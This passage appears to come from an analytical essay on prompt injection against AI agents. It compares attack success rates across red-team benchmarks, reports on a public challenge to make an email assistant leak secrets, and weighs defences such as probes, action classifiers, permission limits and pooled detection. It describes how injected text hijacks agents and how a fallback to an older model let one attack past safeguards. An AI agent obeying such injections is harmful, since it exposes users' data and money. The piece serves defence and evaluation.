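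OpenAI's averages rank Luna as the safest of the three and Sol as the least safe. Gray Swan's attack success rates within 15 attempts reverse that order, at 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, which may explain the reversal, but OpenAI's averages don't show whether repetition also contributed.

OpenAI also reports a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol by GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so this figure only measures resistance to a familiar attacker.

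### Why the scores don't form one curve

The figures at 1, 10, 15, 100 and 200 attempts can't be combined into a single curve for each developer, because they come from different tests. For Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the attack success rate was 21.7% at 100 attempts on the older Gray Swan benchmark and 78.6% at 200 attempts on Shade's computer-use test. Joining those points implies an exponent of about 1.9, as if doubling the attempts had broken nearly three-quarters of the scenarios that had withstood the first 100. Using Shade's coding result instead would make the success rate fall from 21.7% to zero as the attempts increased.

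The exponent depends on the scenarios and the attack, and both changed between these tests. The older benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Shade could refine its attacks.

Even two editions of the same benchmark don't give comparable results. The figure for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September, although the model name and number of attempts were the same. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had begun requiring outside testers to leave its standard classifiers on. A fair curve needs every point to come from the same scenarios, attacker, safeguards and grading.

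### Six thousand failed emails

In June 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval reported on a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and its instructions prohibited it from revealing passwords, changing its own files, running commands or sending data elsewhere because of something in an email. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

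By the rule of three, the average success rate of such attempts is probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05%. At a rate of 0.05%, another 6,000 emails would have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. The rule assumes that attempts are independent, but emails from the same person tend to share ideas. Counting the 2,000 people instead gives a weaker bound, and up to 0.15% of similar people, or about one in 670, might succeed.

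Neither bound applies to an attacker with better methods than the participants had. On the same model, Shade broke most of the computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts each. Those scenarios were easier to attack than a single email assistant with explicit rules, but the contrast shows that a count of failed attacks means little unless we know who the attackers were. Willison was impressed by the result but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

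The challenge also shifted the cost of repeated attempts from the attackers to the defender. Irarrázaval's assistant used $500 worth of tokens, or about eight cents per attempt. Google limited the number of attempts by suspending the assistant's email account, which was receiving too many messages. In a real attack, the suspension would have stopped the attempts but also cut the victim off from the account.

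### Filters on what the agent reads

Anthropic runs probes on the web pages, files and other material that an agent retrieves, and flags text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Gray Swan tested the probes in September with the original Shade and a stronger version. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts each.

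| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | 9.3% | 2.1% | 31 | 18 |
| Stronger Shade | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 | 36 |

The probes cut the success rate per attempt about 4.5-fold against both attackers. They prevented the weaker attacker from breaking 13 scenarios but stopped the stronger one in only two, because 200 attempts were far more than it needed. When Opus 5 was the target, probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.9% to 18.2% of attempts, but it broke all 40 scenarios with or without them.

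A defence against one threat can weaken protection against another. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to the older Opus 4.8, as it did with about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So a classifier meant to stop malicious users was sending honest users' work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

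### Limits on what the agent can do

An injection has to produce an action, such as sending a file or making a payment, and the attacker can't vary the action as freely as the text. So in addition to probes that check incoming text, Anthropic's auto mode has a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the July browser test, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

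The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates that result. Each scenario had only ten attempts, and ten failed attacks are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% on that scenario. Across all 1,290 attempts, the average rate is probably below 0.23%, but even a rate that low could keep producing victims if millions of agents read hostile pages. In September, one attack got past auto mode on Fable 5 after the system had passed the task to Opus 4.8.

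Removing a permission can reduce the success rate of attacks that need it to exactly zero, which a classifier can't do. Suppose half of the scenarios in a test require the agent to send data to a stranger, and software outside the model allows it to send only to addresses the user has approved. The attack success rate then can't exceed 50%, however often the attacker tries. The restriction has to be in the software. The email assistant's rules were instructions to the model, and a good enough injection might make the model ignore them.

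Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed to attack if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it, and one that researches products on the open web doesn't need access to the user's files. Splitting the work between two such agents helps only if one can't pass an attacker's instructions to the other.

Information-flow control makes this separation systematic. The software labels data by where it came from, and anything the agent derives from that data keeps the label. A rule can then stop text in a stranger's email from triggering a payment, or stop private data from leaving the system. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to block indirect injections deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The approach doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording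 the attack doesn't help it get past the rules. But attackers can still exploit actions the rules permit. If the agent is allowed to summarise a hostile email, for example, the email could make the summary false.

These limits also block useful work. Someone may want an agent to pay invoices that arrive by email, which requires it to act on a stranger's text. The software can ask the user to confirm each payment, but a busy user will sometimes approve a false one. If users approve one false payment in twenty, an attacker needs twenty times as many attempts, but confirmation doesn't limit how many they can make. A spending limit would at least contain the loss. As thezvi argues, users who allow unlimited tries should plan for an attack that eventually succeeds.

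### Pooling detection across users

The provider sees many victims' agents, while each victim sees only one, so the provider can count flags for each hostile text instead of each account. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents read a page with a 0.1% chance of success per reading, so without pooling flags across accounts, the attacker would expect ten victims. Suppose a probe flags 5% of the readings but doesn't block them. No account has more than one flag, but if the provider groups flags by text and blocks the page for everyone at the third flag, the block comes after about 60 readings on average. By then, there is only about a 6% chance that anyone has been harmed.

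Blocking a page, like banning an account, is less effective if it has to wait for human review. The provider could block the page automatically until the review is done, which disrupts honest users less than pausing their accounts.

Attackers can respond by using a language model to write a different text for every recipient at almost no cost, so matching exact text would fail. The provider would have to group attempts by something harder to change, such as the website that hosts the text or the address where the agent would send the stolen data. The attacker would have to spend some money and effort to replace these each time, much as they would to replace a banned account.

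Pooling also requires the provider to compare material from different customers' private emails and files. It could compare hashes of web addresses and destinations without keeping the messages, but businesses that store their own records may not share even the hashes. If enough flags can block a website for everyone, an attacker could also try to get a competitor's site blocked by planting suspicious text in its public comments.
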